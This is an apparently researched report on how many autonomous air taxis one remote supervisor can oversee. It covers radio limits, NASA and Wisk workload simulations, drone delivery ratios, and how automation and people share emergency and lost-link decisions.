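- Flights are highly structured and closely match their forecasts, and the operator's software tracks them automatically.
- The supervisor has current information on landing pads, control links, traffic and weather.

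Wisk does not control most of what it needs for one supervisor to oversee three aircraft. The FAA has to approve the routes, and each local air traffic control facility has to sign an agreement. A better autopilot would not make that ratio possible in a city where controllers still wanted to talk to every air taxi several times per flight.

The condition about fewer calls is harder to meet near large cities, where Boeing and Wisk expect most flights to take place. A major airport's approach controllers manage that airspace and already handle dense traffic, including helicopters and small private aircraft that don't follow the air taxi routes. Even with dedicated routes, the companies expect controllers to step in occasionally.

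Boeing and Wisk also accept that two controllers may give instructions to the same supervisor at the same time. They class this as normal, though exceptional, and suggest remedies such as a single button that acknowledges an instruction and carries it out, or equipment for monitoring several frequencies. They say that all of these must first prove safe in human factors studies and operational testing.

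### Why voice radio limits the ratio

Software can fly three air taxis at once, but their supervisor may have three controllers to talk to on three frequencies and can hold only one conversation at a time. Each frequency also carries only one conversation at a time, since two people who transmit together block each other. An airline crew can manage within these limits because it has one aircraft and normally talks to one controller on one frequency.

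If the supervisor is reading back a climb instruction for one taxi when another controller tells a different taxi to turn, the second controller hears no answer and has to repeat the call. Boeing and Wisk give a cruising speed of 110 to 120 knots, so the taxi would fly about half a nautical mile further on its old course during a 15-second delay. That may not matter on an empty route, but a controller who gives an unplanned turn usually has a reason for wanting it soon.

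*Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025) compiles ideas from a working group convened by NASA on how a small number of pilots (m) could oversee a larger number of aircraft (N). The group asked whether a remote pilot could follow several radio frequencies, avoid confusing one aircraft or controller with another, and still answer in time. Late answers might also force controllers to leave more space between aircraft, which would reduce the traffic the airspace can hold. The group raised these as questions and did not test them, and the paper represents neither the group's consensus nor NASA's position. The group thought speech recognition might help with the radio calls but might still leave the pilot without enough awareness of the traffic around each aircraft.

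Much of the paper is about how aircraft could fly without controllers separating them from other traffic. Detect-and-avoid equipment and shared flight data would replace the lookout that pilots keep under visual flight rules. Near airports, controllers could approve blocks of airspace in advance through an automated system, much as the FAA already does for small drones. The remote pilot would stay reachable by radio but make few routine calls.

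The ratio could also change during a flight. An aircraft might leave a busy airport with its own remote pilot, then join a group under a shared pilot once it reached quieter airspace. This would suit a long cargo flight better than an air taxi. If a 30-minute taxi flight needed its own supervisor for five minutes at each end and shared one with two other taxis in between, it would use almost 17 minutes of a supervisor's time. That is 44% less than if it had its own supervisor for the whole flight, while sharing one throughout would save 67%.

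Another idea is to match each supervisor to a single controller. The supervisor would oversee only the aircraft in that controller's sector, on one frequency, and hand each aircraft to a colleague as it left the sector. The supervisor would then have to understand one piece of airspace instead of three. But the operator would need a supervisor for every sector its aircraft might enter, including after an unexpected reroute, and controllers often split or combine sectors as traffic changes. Lacher's group also worried about frequent handovers, and about controllers mixing up aircraft when the same voice answers for all of them.

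Boeing and Wisk mention this arrangement as a possibility, but they rely mainly on making calls rare. In the first years, their taxis would fly under instrument rules, and controllers would still keep traffic apart. Overseeing well over three aircraft probably requires different rules. SkyGrid's *Enabling Scalable Urban Air Mobility Through Automated Flight Rules* (2026) proposes a category of flight rules under which aircraft use automation to manage conflicts with other traffic. SkyGrid, which makes airspace software, has worked on these rules with Boeing and Wisk. Lovegren likewise said that Wisk and the FAA would have to reduce or eliminate radio calls for individual takeoffs, among other things, before a supervisor could take on more aircraft.

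Reliable Robotics wants better radio infrastructure, however many aircraft each supervisor ends up overseeing. Rose asked Congress for a ground network that would connect remote pilots and controllers directly, while letting other users listen in as they do on the radio today. This would relieve crowded frequencies and remove the relay through the aircraft, but someone would still have to listen to each call and answer it.

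### What each extra aircraft saves and demands

The three calculations here are illustrations. The 30-minute flight is the upper limit in Boeing and Wisk's plan, but the other figures, such as the supervisor's hourly cost and the time each taxi needs, are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

If one supervisor oversees N aircraft, each aircraft needs 1/N of a supervisor. Going from one aircraft to three cuts supervision labor per aircraft by 67%, and going from one to ten cuts it by 90%. If a supervisor costs $60 an hour and a half-hour flight carries four passengers, supervision costs $7.50 per passenger with one aircraft per supervisor, $2.50 with three and 75 cents with ten. The first two extra aircraft therefore save $5 per passenger, and the next seven save only $1.75 more. A large operator would still care about the difference, because 300 taxis in the air need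 100 supervisors if each oversees three and 30 if each oversees ten.

Attention works differently. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out. It uses the neglect time, which is how long a machine can safely go without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the person needs for it at each turn. If an air taxi can go 10 minutes without attention and then needs 2 minutes, the formula gives:

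fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6

The supervisor can attend to five other taxis during the 10 minutes, and the "plus one" is the taxi that has just had its turn. Six is an absolute limit because a supervisor with six taxis on this schedule is always busy. A supervisor with three taxis is busy half the time.

The formula also assumes that no two taxis need attention at the same time. In slides on controlling several aircraft, NASA researchers add a third factor, the distribution of demands over time. If the demands in this example came at random, a supervisor busy with one of three taxis would have about a 31% chance that at least one of the others needed attention too. With six taxis, the chance would be about 60%. Bad weather makes overlapping demands more likely than they would be at random, because it can affect every taxi in a city at once. If a storm cut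 the neglect time to 5 minutes and raised the interaction time to 5 minutes, the fan-out would fall to two, so three taxis would be too many for one supervisor.

An air taxi that flies for 30 minutes and spends 15 on the ground completes a cycle every 45 minutes. Three taxis on that schedule make four takeoffs and four landings an hour, an average of one every seven and a half minutes, and their supervisor also has to review and accept four flight plans an hour. Shorter flights add to this work. A 30-nautical-mile flight at 120 knots takes only 15 minutes, so with the same time on the ground, three taxis would make six takeoffs and six landings an hour.

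The table applies the same assumptions to the numbers that Lovegren mentioned.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Labor saved | Supervision cost per passenger | Share of supervisor's time needed | Takeoffs and landings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $7.50 | 17% | about 3 |
| 3 | 67% | $2.50 | 50% | 8 |
| 5 | 80% | $1.50 | 83% | about 13 |
| 8 | 88% | $0.94 | 133% | about 21 |
| 10 | 90% | $0.75 | 167% | about 27 |

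Each added aircraft saves less than the one before but adds the same amount of work. For a supervisor with ten taxis to be no busier than one with three, each interaction would have to take about half a minute instead of two minutes. That might be possible if software handled the radio and routine checks, roughly as Wisk hopes. Supervising ten taxis would therefore be a different job from the one in the 2023 plan, which includes separate confirmations before each takeoff and landing.

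### Operations already flying

Delivery drone pilots can oversee many more aircraft at once than Wisk plans for its supervisors. Around 2023, NBAA reported that one pilot at Zipline, a drone delivery company, could monitor up to six aircraft in the United States and more than 20 abroad. An FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) that took effect in January 2025 also allows up to six drones per remote pilot, all in one operating area. In November 2025, another FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) raised the limit to ten at restricted sites, with visual observers and no paid cargo.

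Zipline has since gone much further, listing a ratio of 1:100 among its "key enabling approvals" in slides for a regional aviation meeting in May 2026 (Zipline, 2026). The ratio appears next to a timeline of the company's American launches, but the slides don't name the authority that approved it or give the number of drones a pilot usually oversees. The company's July 2026 job advertisement, *Fleet Commander (Remote Pilot in Command)*, makes one pilot accountable for "multiple concurrent aircraft" but doesn't specify how many.

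Zipline wants such a high ratio because of the number of flights it plans. The company is seeking FAA approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). If each flight took ten minutes and the flights were spread evenly over 16 hours, about 1,350 drones would be in the air at once. Supervising them would take 226 pilots at a ratio of 1:6, or 14 at 1:100.

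These numbers are a weak guide to air taxis, mainly because a drone operator can accept losing a drone. Zipline's drones weigh less than 55 pounds, and the January 2025 waiver requires a working parachute. The Caravan is an 8,000-pound aircraft, and an air taxi carries passengers. When a small drone has a serious fault, ending the flight early may be the safest choice, and the pilot can leave that to the software, but an air taxi has to reach a place where its passengers can get out.

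Drone pilots also have far less talking to do. Lacher's group notes that operations with several aircraft per pilot usually involve small drones in airspace where controllers don't routinely provide services. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) describes a study of pilots at Wing, another delivery company, by Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues. Adams told the working group that communication requirements affected workload more than the number of drones did. This partly supports Wisk, since it suggests that a person can oversee many automated aircraft when few of them require conversation. But Wisk's taxis will fly in airspace with controllers and other traffic, so the company can't assume the same ratio until its supervisors have as little radio communication to handle as drone pilots do. Mike Politowicz, a NASA researcher, told Aerospace America that the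 right number depends on what the operator is asked to do.

Larger uncrewed aircraft would make a better comparison, but their operators have published less. AIN's *Elroy Air Flies First Uncrewed Logistics Demonstrations under eIPP* (2026) reports that Elroy Air made its Louisiana flights with the helicopter operator Bristow. Elroy Air does not appear to have said how many of its Chaparral cargo aircraft one person would oversee in regular service.

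The closest match to Wisk is EHang, a Chinese company whose EH216-S carries passengers without a pilot. PBS's *Flying taxis are still in development in China* reports that China's aviation regulator has granted certificates for commercial passenger service. The certificates are limited in scope, and EHang describes paid sightseeing flights along designated routes, with flights from one place to another still to come. EHang says its customers and partners have set up more than 40 sites, some with routine flights, according to Urban Air Mobility News.

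EHang's ground system monitors and dispatches the whole fleet and can intervene in an emergency, but the company does not appear to have published the number of aircraft per ground operator. That number would be more useful than Zipline's 1:100 ratio for judging Wisk's plan, although EHang's sightseeing loops are easier to supervise than a taxi network around a major airport.

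## What simulator tests have measured about workload

Workload means roughly how much of a person's mental capacity a job takes up. Researchers measure it to find out how many aircraft one person can oversee, because an overloaded supervisor answers the radio late, forgets a step or loses track of an aircraft. Wisk has run workload tests since at least 2023 but does not appear to have published any figures. NASA has published figures, mostly from tests in which pilots or drone operators did a different job from the one Wisk plans.

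### Wisk's tests up to 2025

In its November 2023 article on the supervisor's role, Wisk described several months of tests in which pilots and non-pilots tried out the workstation. The most recent round was meant to see how someone managing several aircraft coped with several flight plan changes ordered by air traffic control. This was a sensible early focus because the 1:3 ratio depends heavily on radio calls.

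After each round of tests, Wisk adjusted the screens and procedures. Some approaches improved performance significantly and others only moderately, but the company said it could not share details. It did not say how many people took part or how the non-pilots compared with the pilots, a comparison that would have helped in deciding whom to hire.

Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* (2025) describes the method in more detail. The company's human factors team first models the supervisor's tasks in software to predict where workload will build up. For example, if each landing needed 40 seconds of a supervisor's attention and three aircraft arrived within a minute, a model would show the supervisor falling behind before anyone had built a screen. Participants then manage several virtual aircraft in a simulator, in normal and abnormal situations.

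During these sessions, Wisk records completed tasks, errors and reaction times, and participants fill in a workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. The company also tracks their eye movements and heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which tends to fall during mental effort. Eye tracking could show, for example, that a supervisor had not looked at one of three aircraft for five minutes. Using several measures makes sense because a person may feel comfortable while missing an alert. Wisk's account contains no results from any of these measures.

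The simulator seems fairly realistic. Wisk's *From Autonomy Lab to Fleet Operations*, a poster about its laboratory in Mountain View, California, describes a simulator that uses live air traffic data and the mission management software Wisk intends to put on its aircraft. The supervisor waits for a controller's spoken release, then clicks one button for liftoff and another to execute the command. Other staff play the vertiport manager and the maintenance team, so the supervisor has to coordinate with people as well as watch a screen.

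### The July 2026 simulation with NASA

Wisk's most ambitious test connected this laboratory to NASA Ames Research Center's Future Flight Central, a two-story airport simulator with a 360-degree view. Over four days, Wisk supervisors oversaw simulated flights between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, south of San Francisco Bay. The airports are about 65 kilometers apart, according to Aerospace America, so each flight would take less than 20 minutes at the cruising speed Boeing and Wisk plan. The aircraft followed fixed instrument routes among conventional traffic.

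NASA supplied air traffic controllers, who spoke to the supervisors and used their existing tools and procedures. This tested the radio problem better than an exercise in which software sends the instructions. Wisk and NASA jointly wrote the scenarios, which included routine flights and contingencies. Annie Cheng, Wisk's lead program manager for operations, told Aerospace America that in an emergency an aircraft might break off its landing, known as a missed approach, and then land somewhere else. Some supervisors had more than one emergency at a time.

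The teams recorded how quickly supervisors answered calls, how long tasks waited, and how well supervisors understood the situation. They measured workload with the Task Load Index and the Bedford Workload Scale. Wisk announced on July 15 that the simulation had provided evidence that the 1:3 ratio is feasible.

Neither Wisk nor NASA appears to have published the numbers behind that conclusion. The public accounts omit how many supervisors took part, what scores they gave, how often they answered late, and what result would have counted as a failure. Wisk also declined to tell Aerospace America how many flights it simulated at a time or per day. NASA's general description of its research is more cautious than Wisk's announcement. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* quotes NASA as saying that one pilot "could potentially manage multiple aircraft remotely"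 in the future.

It would also help to know whether the same supervisors flew the same scenarios with one or two aircraft. Without that comparison, even a good workload score at 1:3 would not show how much work the third aircraft added or how close the supervisors were to their limit. The supervisors were Wisk's own, which was reasonable for finding out whether the job is possible, but a newly hired supervisor might do worse.

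Cheng said the test was also meant to persuade people inside and outside the industry that remote supervision can work "without major changes in air traffic control". Response times would probably be the most useful evidence on that point, because a controller who has to repeat calls will notice the difference whatever the supervisor's workload score.

### How the two workload scales work

Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland introduced the NASA Task Load Index in 1988. After finishing a task, a person rates it on six scales, usually from 0 to 100:

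- mental demand
- physical demand
- temporal demand, or time pressure
- performance, where a higher rating means the person felt less successful
- effort
- frustration

In the original version, the person also looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of these scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person picks a scale becomes its weight:

overall score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

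Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take a plain average, which can change the score considerably for desk work. Suppose a supervisor rates mental demand 80, physical demand 10, time pressure 90, performance 50, effort 70 and frustration 60. The plain average is 60. If the weights, in the same order, are 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1, the overall score is 76, mainly because the low rating for physical demand no longer counts. Wisk has not said which version it used, so a single published score would still be hard to interpret.

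The index is most useful for identifying what kind of strain a task causes. If adding a third aircraft raises time pressure but not mental demand, engineers might do better to space out the landings than to redesign the display. The index's main weakness here is that people usually fill it in after a session, so one rating covers both 30 quiet minutes and two frantic ones. There is also no agreed score above which a job becomes unsafe.

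Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment at Bedford developed the Bedford scale for test pilots. The pilot answers yes-or-no questions about whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without a reduction. The answers lead to a rating from 1 to 10, defined mostly by the pilot's spare capacity. A 1 means the workload was insignificant, a 3 means the pilot had enough spare capacity for any desirable extra task, a 6 means the pilot had little spare capacity, and a 10 means the pilot had to abandon the task.

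Spare capacity is close to what someone choosing a ratio of aircraft to supervisors wants to know. A supervisor who rates the workload of three aircraft at 3 might manage a fourth, while one who rates it at 7 would probably struggle if any of the three developed a fault. The rating does not show what used up the capacity, so there is good reason to use both scales.

Neither scale measures situation awareness, which means knowing what the aircraft are doing, what that implies and what is likely to happen next. Researchers often test it by freezing a simulation and asking questions, such as which aircraft is climbing. In Julie Adams's study of Wing's delivery drone pilots, according to Aptima, the pilots' workload was lowest when they had two traffic conflicts at once, but their situation awareness also fell. Judged by workload alone, those trials would have seemed the easiest.

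### One pilot avoiding traffic for several aircraft

The fullest published results come from a NASA Ames simulation described in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues. Each pilot flew one, three and five simulated Reapers (large military drones) in separate 40-minute runs. The researchers varied the order of the runs so that practice would not favor any one number of aircraft. The abstract gives 16 pilots, but the description of the method gives 15, which fits the statistics. The participants were active-duty drone pilots who averaged about 1,700 hours of uncrewed flying.

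The pilots' first duty was to keep their aircraft clear of other traffic, in airspace modeled on a busy day near Oakland, California. Each run contained six planned conflicts. A yellow alert left time to tell air traffic control before turning, and a red one required an immediate maneuver. Between conflicts, the pilots sent aircraft to circle over places on a map for four or five minutes, ran checklists, answered chat messages and twice searched for something with a camera. The main display showed full traffic information for only one aircraft at a time, so pilots had to click on another aircraft to see its conflict in full.

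| Average result, except for the conflict counts | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to first avoiding maneuver | 12 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Conflicts in which separation was lost | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Extra time circling after a task was done | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |
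| Circling tasks completed per run | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Circling tasks completed per aircraft | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The pilots kept their aircraft safely apart in 99% of the conflicts. They lost separation three times, meaning that aircraft passed closer than a set safety distance, which is well short of a collision. Losses increased with the number of aircraft, but three cases are too few to show a trend. Only one, with five aircraft, happened because a pilot responded too late. In the other two, pilots avoided the traffic but then turned back toward their route too soon. There were no losses with one aircraft, but the true failure rate could still be around 3%, so a study of this size can't show that an arrangement is safe enough for passengers.

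The slower average response with three or five aircraft came almost entirely from conflicts that happened at the same time. When only one aircraft was in conflict, the number under the pilot's control made no significant difference to response time. When two were in conflict, pilots responded first to the one already on the main display, in about 17 seconds. They took about 30 seconds to respond to the other, twice as long as when it was the only one in conflict. Sometimes the pilot did not know about the second conflict until its yellow alert turned red and sounded again.

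Pilots did much worse on jobs without an alarm. No sound marked the end of a conflict, so they often turned to another aircraft and left the first one off course. They also lost track of the stopwatches that showed when an aircraft had finished circling. With five aircraft, the average delay was more than three and a half minutes, which could matter a lot for an electric air taxi holding for a landing pad. This is a fairly strong argument for having air taxis return to their routes automatically, which Boeing and Wisk's plan allows but does not require.

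In a study by Monk and colleagues, each aircraft completed about as many tasks when a pilot had three aircraft as when a pilot had one. Going from three aircraft to five, a 67% increase, raised the total number of completed tasks by only 36%. Monk and colleagues conclude that efficiency fell drastically as pilots took on more aircraft, but that depends on the measure of efficiency. The pilots said that three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage.

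This result gives only limited support to Wisk's 1:3 ratio, because the match is partly a coincidence. Wisk's supervisor would have less flying to do, since the air taxi follows its own route and avoids urgent conflicts by itself. About 70% of the Reaper pilots said they would be comfortable with automatic avoidance when a threat needed immediate action. But the pilots worked with one retired controller, while Wisk's supervisor may have to answer several controllers. The Reapers also carried no passengers and did not have to land.

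Monk and colleagues had already tested pilots managing several aircraft in a simulated air traffic control sector before Wisk's July test. That casts some doubt on Wisk's description of its test, reported by Aerospace America, as the first such study in controlled airspace. The claim may still hold for air taxis on instrument routes.

### MPATH and the supposed limit of four

NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia has approached the problem by designing the supervisor's workstation. Its control software, MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans), is used with small drones that stand in for air taxis. MPATH was built for research on overseeing several aircraft, but it began with one aircraft per person.

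*MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, reports two such studies from 2021 and 2022. Six Langley drone operators each completed 17 simulated flights, and seven operators flew real drones while observers in the field kept watch. The operators loaded flight plans, launched and landed the drones, and watched the software reroute them. They then rated the software's usability in an 18-question survey, which did not measure workload.

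The operators generally liked MPATH but rated its error messages poorly. They complained of frequent unimportant alerts, and the researchers warned that people who keep dismissing such alerts may eventually dismiss an important one. The feedback also included a case in which an operator with only one aircraft to watch did not notice a lost link until after the flight.

Later in 2022, in a trial with no outside participants, one researcher used MPATH to control two aircraft, one real and one simulated. The researchers wanted to switch between aircraft with one click, see more about the aircraft they were not controlling, and confirm which one they had selected before sending a command. A supervisor controlling more than one air taxi could send an instruction to the wrong one, and a workload score might not reveal the mistake.

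Researchers from Langley and the Florida Institute of Technology presented the better-known MPATH result in January 2026, at a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. They had flown five drones at once, with a separate person monitoring each, and then simulated one person monitoring several. When they also showed operators still pictures of a screen with 10 vehicles, the operators worried that so much information would weaken their attention. According to Aerospace America, the researchers wrote that going from 4 vehicles to 10 would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface.

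The paper is apparently the one on interface design by Xiaomeng Sun and colleagues, which comes first in AIAA's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2026), the published papers from that part of the conference. Judging by the title, the researchers were studying what the screen should show, not the largest safe number of aircraft.

Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, drew a stronger conclusion. She told Aerospace America that the researchers had "indicated firmly that more than four aircraft would be problematic" and called this the first practical indication of a ratio of aircraft to supervisors. By July, the magazine was describing the work as a NASA finding that more than four aircraft could overwhelm one person.

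Michael Politowicz, one of the paper's authors, was more careful, saying that results from one type of operation don't necessarily apply to another. The published quotations support his reading better than Stouffer's. Nobody in the 10-vehicle part of the study supervised 10 moving aircraft, and comparing 4 aircraft with 10 reveals little about 5 or 6. Samantha Emerson, a scientist at Aptima, likewise told DroneLife (2026) that the limit depends on the surrounding traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role, as well as the number of aircraft.

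In the same paper, operators consistently said that they could not monitor several vehicles at once and would need automation for the routine work so that they could deal with problems one at a time. This fits the 30-second wait that Monk and colleagues measured. A ratio of 1:3 may work well when one air taxi has a problem but rather badly when two do, so the unpublished results from Wisk's double emergencies would be very valuable.

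### Short, busy sessions

Langley also designed an experiment around a role similar to that of Wisk's supervisor. In *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024), participants watch 10-minute recordings of either two or four air taxis, numbers chosen to fall on either side of Wisk's three. A memory task interrupts them, as a radio call or a fault on one aircraft might. They see a series of positions on a screen and judge whether each matches the one three steps earlier. The researchers then ask about the aircraft's locations, altitudes and next moves to find out how much the participants have lost track of.

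The plan was to test 30 drone operators and pilots. Eight had taken part by October 2024, when Chancey and Politowicz presented the design without results. They cited earlier work suggesting that performance drops significantly once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time. If each air taxi needs two minutes of attention in every 12, as assumed earlier, a supervisor would pass 70% with the fifth aircraft. But the threshold came from a study of people controlling missiles in flight, so it may not apply to air taxis.

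All of these tests are much better at detecting overload than boredom. The pilots in the Ames simulation met a conflict about every seven minutes for 40 minutes, and Wisk described its July test as a "high-workload environment". Researchers choose such conditions because they need to see what happens when several things go wrong together. But a supervisor who copes with two emergencies in a simulator has been expecting emergencies all day, and may not cope as well after hours in which nothing has gone wrong.

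Too little work can also be a problem. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* lists both "underload" and overload among the things NASA's working group wants to avoid when it sets ratios. Chancey and Politowicz noted that situation awareness can fall when workload is low. A Bedford rating of 1 would not distinguish a supervisor who was handling the job comfortably from one who had stopped paying attention.

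Suppose a fault that needs the supervisor occurs once in every 1,000 hours of flight. A supervisor who always has three aircraft in the air would meet one about every 333 hours, or once in 42 eight-hour shifts. Four full days of testing would most likely contain no faults, so researchers have to add them, and participants soon learn to watch for them.

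## Who acts in an emergency

Wisk does not want a flight's safety to depend on how quickly a supervisor reacts to a rare fault. Reliable Robotics also programs its aircraft to respond to failures, but its chief executive, Robert Rose, wants a person to decide when every option is bad. Both companies need software that can finish a flight with no help from the ground, but they differ over what a person should contribute when the control link is working.

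### The case for software and the case for a person

Jonathan Lovegren, Wisk's autonomy chief, told Aviation Week that the company doesn't expect a supervisor to step in during an emergency, and that expecting it "introduces more risk". He argues that people are bad at going from a relaxed state to intense work within moments. So if something critical fails in the propulsion or flight systems, the aircraft starts an automatic landing without waiting for anyone.

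Trained pilots can shut down the wrong engine in an emergency. In February 2015, one engine of TransAsia Airways Flight 235 lost power just after takeoff from Taipei, and the captain shut down the other engine, which was working. The crash killed 43 people. That crew was in the cockpit and already busy with the takeoff, whereas a supervisor watching three uneventful flights would have more to catch up on.

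Lovegren also pointed out that pilot error plays a part in a large majority of accidents. But accident records mostly leave out the flights on which a pilot dealt with a fault and landed normally, so they can't show by themselves that removing the pilot lowers the risk.

A student pilot learns to glide after an engine failure and then demonstrates it to an examiner. For an automated aircraft, Rose told Buonocore, engineers have to describe the situation in great detail and write code that responds correctly every time. That works for failures they have thought of, but Rose, who called human adaptability "remarkable", expects some emergencies to develop in ways that still call for a person's judgment.

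*Frontiers of Engineering* (2011), a collection of papers from a 2010 engineering symposium, made an older version of this argument. It described aircraft automation as "rigid" and said that a jammed control surface, icing or structural damage required a human's "intervention and ingenuity". Automation has improved a great deal since then, so the description is weak evidence of what today's aircraft can do. It is still hard to write procedures in advance for damage that no engineer modeled.

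The best-known example of a choice between bad options supports both companies' positions to some extent. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit geese near New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger judged that the aircraft could not safely reach a runway and landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the collision. All 155 people on board survived. In later simulator tests, some pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway, but a pilot who waited 35 seconds, to allow time to understand the problem, did not. Sullenberger found an option that few engineers would have programmed, but a computer that turned back immediately might have reached a runway.

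Rose's position depends heavily on how long the aircraft waits for its remote pilot. The link may fail in the same emergency, so the software needs to have its own choice ready. It could head for the best landing site immediately and let the remote pilot pick a different one on the way, without losing time. Rose has not said publicly whether Reliable Robotics' system works like this.

In Boeing and Wisk's concept of operations, the aircraft starts its emergency procedures by itself and notifies the supervisor, who can override them if the link to the aircraft still works. Lovegren's remarks therefore mean that the flight must be able to end safely if the supervisor does nothing, not that Wisk forbids the supervisor to act.

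Reliable Robotics gives its remote pilot more authority, but not manual control. In Global Aerospace's *The Future of Autonomous Aircraft* (2024), Reliable Robotics' chief business officer, Myles Goeller, said the remote pilot would have final authority over the flight but no stick, rudder or throttle, a point Rose's description had left open. The pilot would instead change the flight path through the flight management system and a special panel. In practice, a pilot facing two bad options would choose where the aircraft goes, and the automation would fly it there.

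Xwing, like Wisk, has the aircraft act first. Paul and Murphy wrote in 2024 that Xwing's aircraft "handles failures and contingencies automatically". Unlike Lovegren, they did not argue that relying on a person makes an emergency more dangerous, and unlike Rose, they did not reserve any decision for a person. Joby now calls its supervisor the pilot in command but does not appear to have said which emergency decisions that person would make.

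Emergency choices can also be harder when the aircraft carries passengers. If an uncrewed cargo plane loses its engine, the only people at risk are on the ground or in other aircraft, so a remote pilot can give up the plane and its cargo to protect them. In an air taxi, protecting the passengers may endanger people below. Wisk therefore faces the harder version of Rose's dilemma, although it is the company that wants to depend less on a person.

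Boeing and Wisk give onboard automation the main responsibility for starting the response to a set of emergencies. That set includes medical emergencies, which don't fit this approach very well. Sensors can detect a failing motor, but a person probably has to notice that a passenger is having a heart attack. Passengers can report it with the help button, so a person would act first. Boeing and Wisk do not say who would then choose between the nearest pad and one closer to a hospital.

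### When the control link fails

If a Wisk air taxi loses its link during a flight, it tries to reconnect while continuing along its route under the last clearance from air traffic control. If it can't reconnect, it sets its transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, to 7400, the code that signals to controllers that an uncrewed aircraft has lost its link.

The supervisor contacts the controllers through another channel, checks that the aircraft is sending the code, and tells them that the aircraft is following its onboard procedures. The controllers then begin their lost-link procedures. The plan also calls for coordination with vertiport managers so that landing sites are available along the way. The plan does not specify how long the aircraft should keep trying to reconnect before it sends the code.

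Until the link returns, the supervisor can't change the flight. If a second fault occurs, the aircraft moves on to its emergency procedures without the supervisor's approval. It also has to land without the final system check and landing command that a supervisor normally provides.

A link could fail during a detour, such as when a controller has told the taxi to fly east instead of following its route. Without a programmed way back to the route, the taxi might keep flying east. Boeing and Wisk say the aircraft will maintain "closed loop trajectories" for this situation, which seems to mean that any temporary detour includes a way back.

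The supervisor's voice normally reaches the aircraft's radio over the same link as the commands, so a failure of that link may cut off both. The supervisor therefore needs another way to communicate, such as the telephone call that Rose mentioned.

Boeing and Wisk classify a lost link as a loss of efficiency, not a threat to life. This is reasonable for a taxi with a clear route and a free pad, because the aircraft behaves as everyone expected. It is less convincing if another aircraft has an emergency on the same route, because the taxi will not receive an instruction to turn and controllers have to move all the other aircraft instead.

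Xwing's procedure is similar, but it explicitly includes a diversion. Paul and Murphy wrote that the aircraft may declare a lost link after a network outage, an equipment failure or a long interruption. It then either continues on its planned path or goes to a second location, depending on the plan it carries. Monitoring equipment in the control center alerts the supervisor, who can contact controllers by other means. Paul and Murphy don't say how long an interruption has to last before the aircraft may declare a lost link.

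Xwing also tried to make lost links rarer by using different kinds of connection. Ground radio is fast but needs antennas nearby, while satellites cover more area with a longer delay. If a hill or a steep turn blocks one, the other may still work. Reliable Robotics also combines the two, using the Iridium and Viasat satellite networks, and ground radio for busy areas around airports.

Reliable Robotics has the most specific public plan for testing these failures in flight. In December 2025, it announced a NASA contract for demonstration flights of its automated Caravan around airports (Reliable Robotics, 2025). The flights are to include lost-link procedures, encounters with other traffic while visual observers keep watch, and weak or missing GPS signals. The last flight is to have nobody on board. A separate NASA agreement covers simulations, including one of a lost link.

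The company does not appear to have published results from either program. It has promised NASA, the FAA and standards organizations a summary of the data, so they may see results that the public doesn't. Daleo reported that the flights the company began at Albuquerque in October 2026 included automated taxi, takeoff and landing, but those are normal operations. When results from the NASA flights appear, they should show whether the aircraft follows its lost-link plan and whether controllers can work around it. They will be less useful for judging how a crew responds to a surprise, because a crew that switches off a link on purpose expects the loss.

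### When a motor or battery fails

According to Boeing and Wisk, the taxi and the supervisor's workstation both continuously compare the energy left with the energy needed. The aim is for the taxi to be able to reach a planned alternate site from any point on its route. If a failing battery or a strong headwind puts its destination out of reach, the taxi diverts by itself. Lovegren's automatic landing covers the more serious case in which it must land soon.

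Boeing and Wisk describe three kinds of place where it could go:

- another vertiport with room for it, which they prefer because staff there can help the passengers
- a secure emergency landing zone along the route, with equipment that tracks whether the site is free
- a non-secure zone, such as a golf course, that surveyors have judged suitable and usually empty

The supervisor receives an alert and can see the aircraft's health, its energy reserves and the actual winds. If the link is working, the supervisor can still overrule the software's choice of site. The plan does not specify whether the alert includes the software's reasons for its choice or the options it rejected, both of which a supervisor would need to know to improve on that choice.

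A supervisor may not have time to improve on the automatic response. Assuming, for illustration, that a taxi descends at 1,000 feet per minute, it would land in 72 seconds from the lowest planned cruising height, 1,200 feet, and in four minutes from the highest, 4,000 feet. Pilots in NASA's simulation with Reapers took about 30 seconds to respond to the second of two conflicts, and a similar delay would use up much of the 72 seconds. Lovegren's case for an automatic response is very strong at the lower height. At 4,000 feet, a supervisor might still be able to use information the software doesn't have, such as a vertiport manager's warning that people have gathered on the pad.

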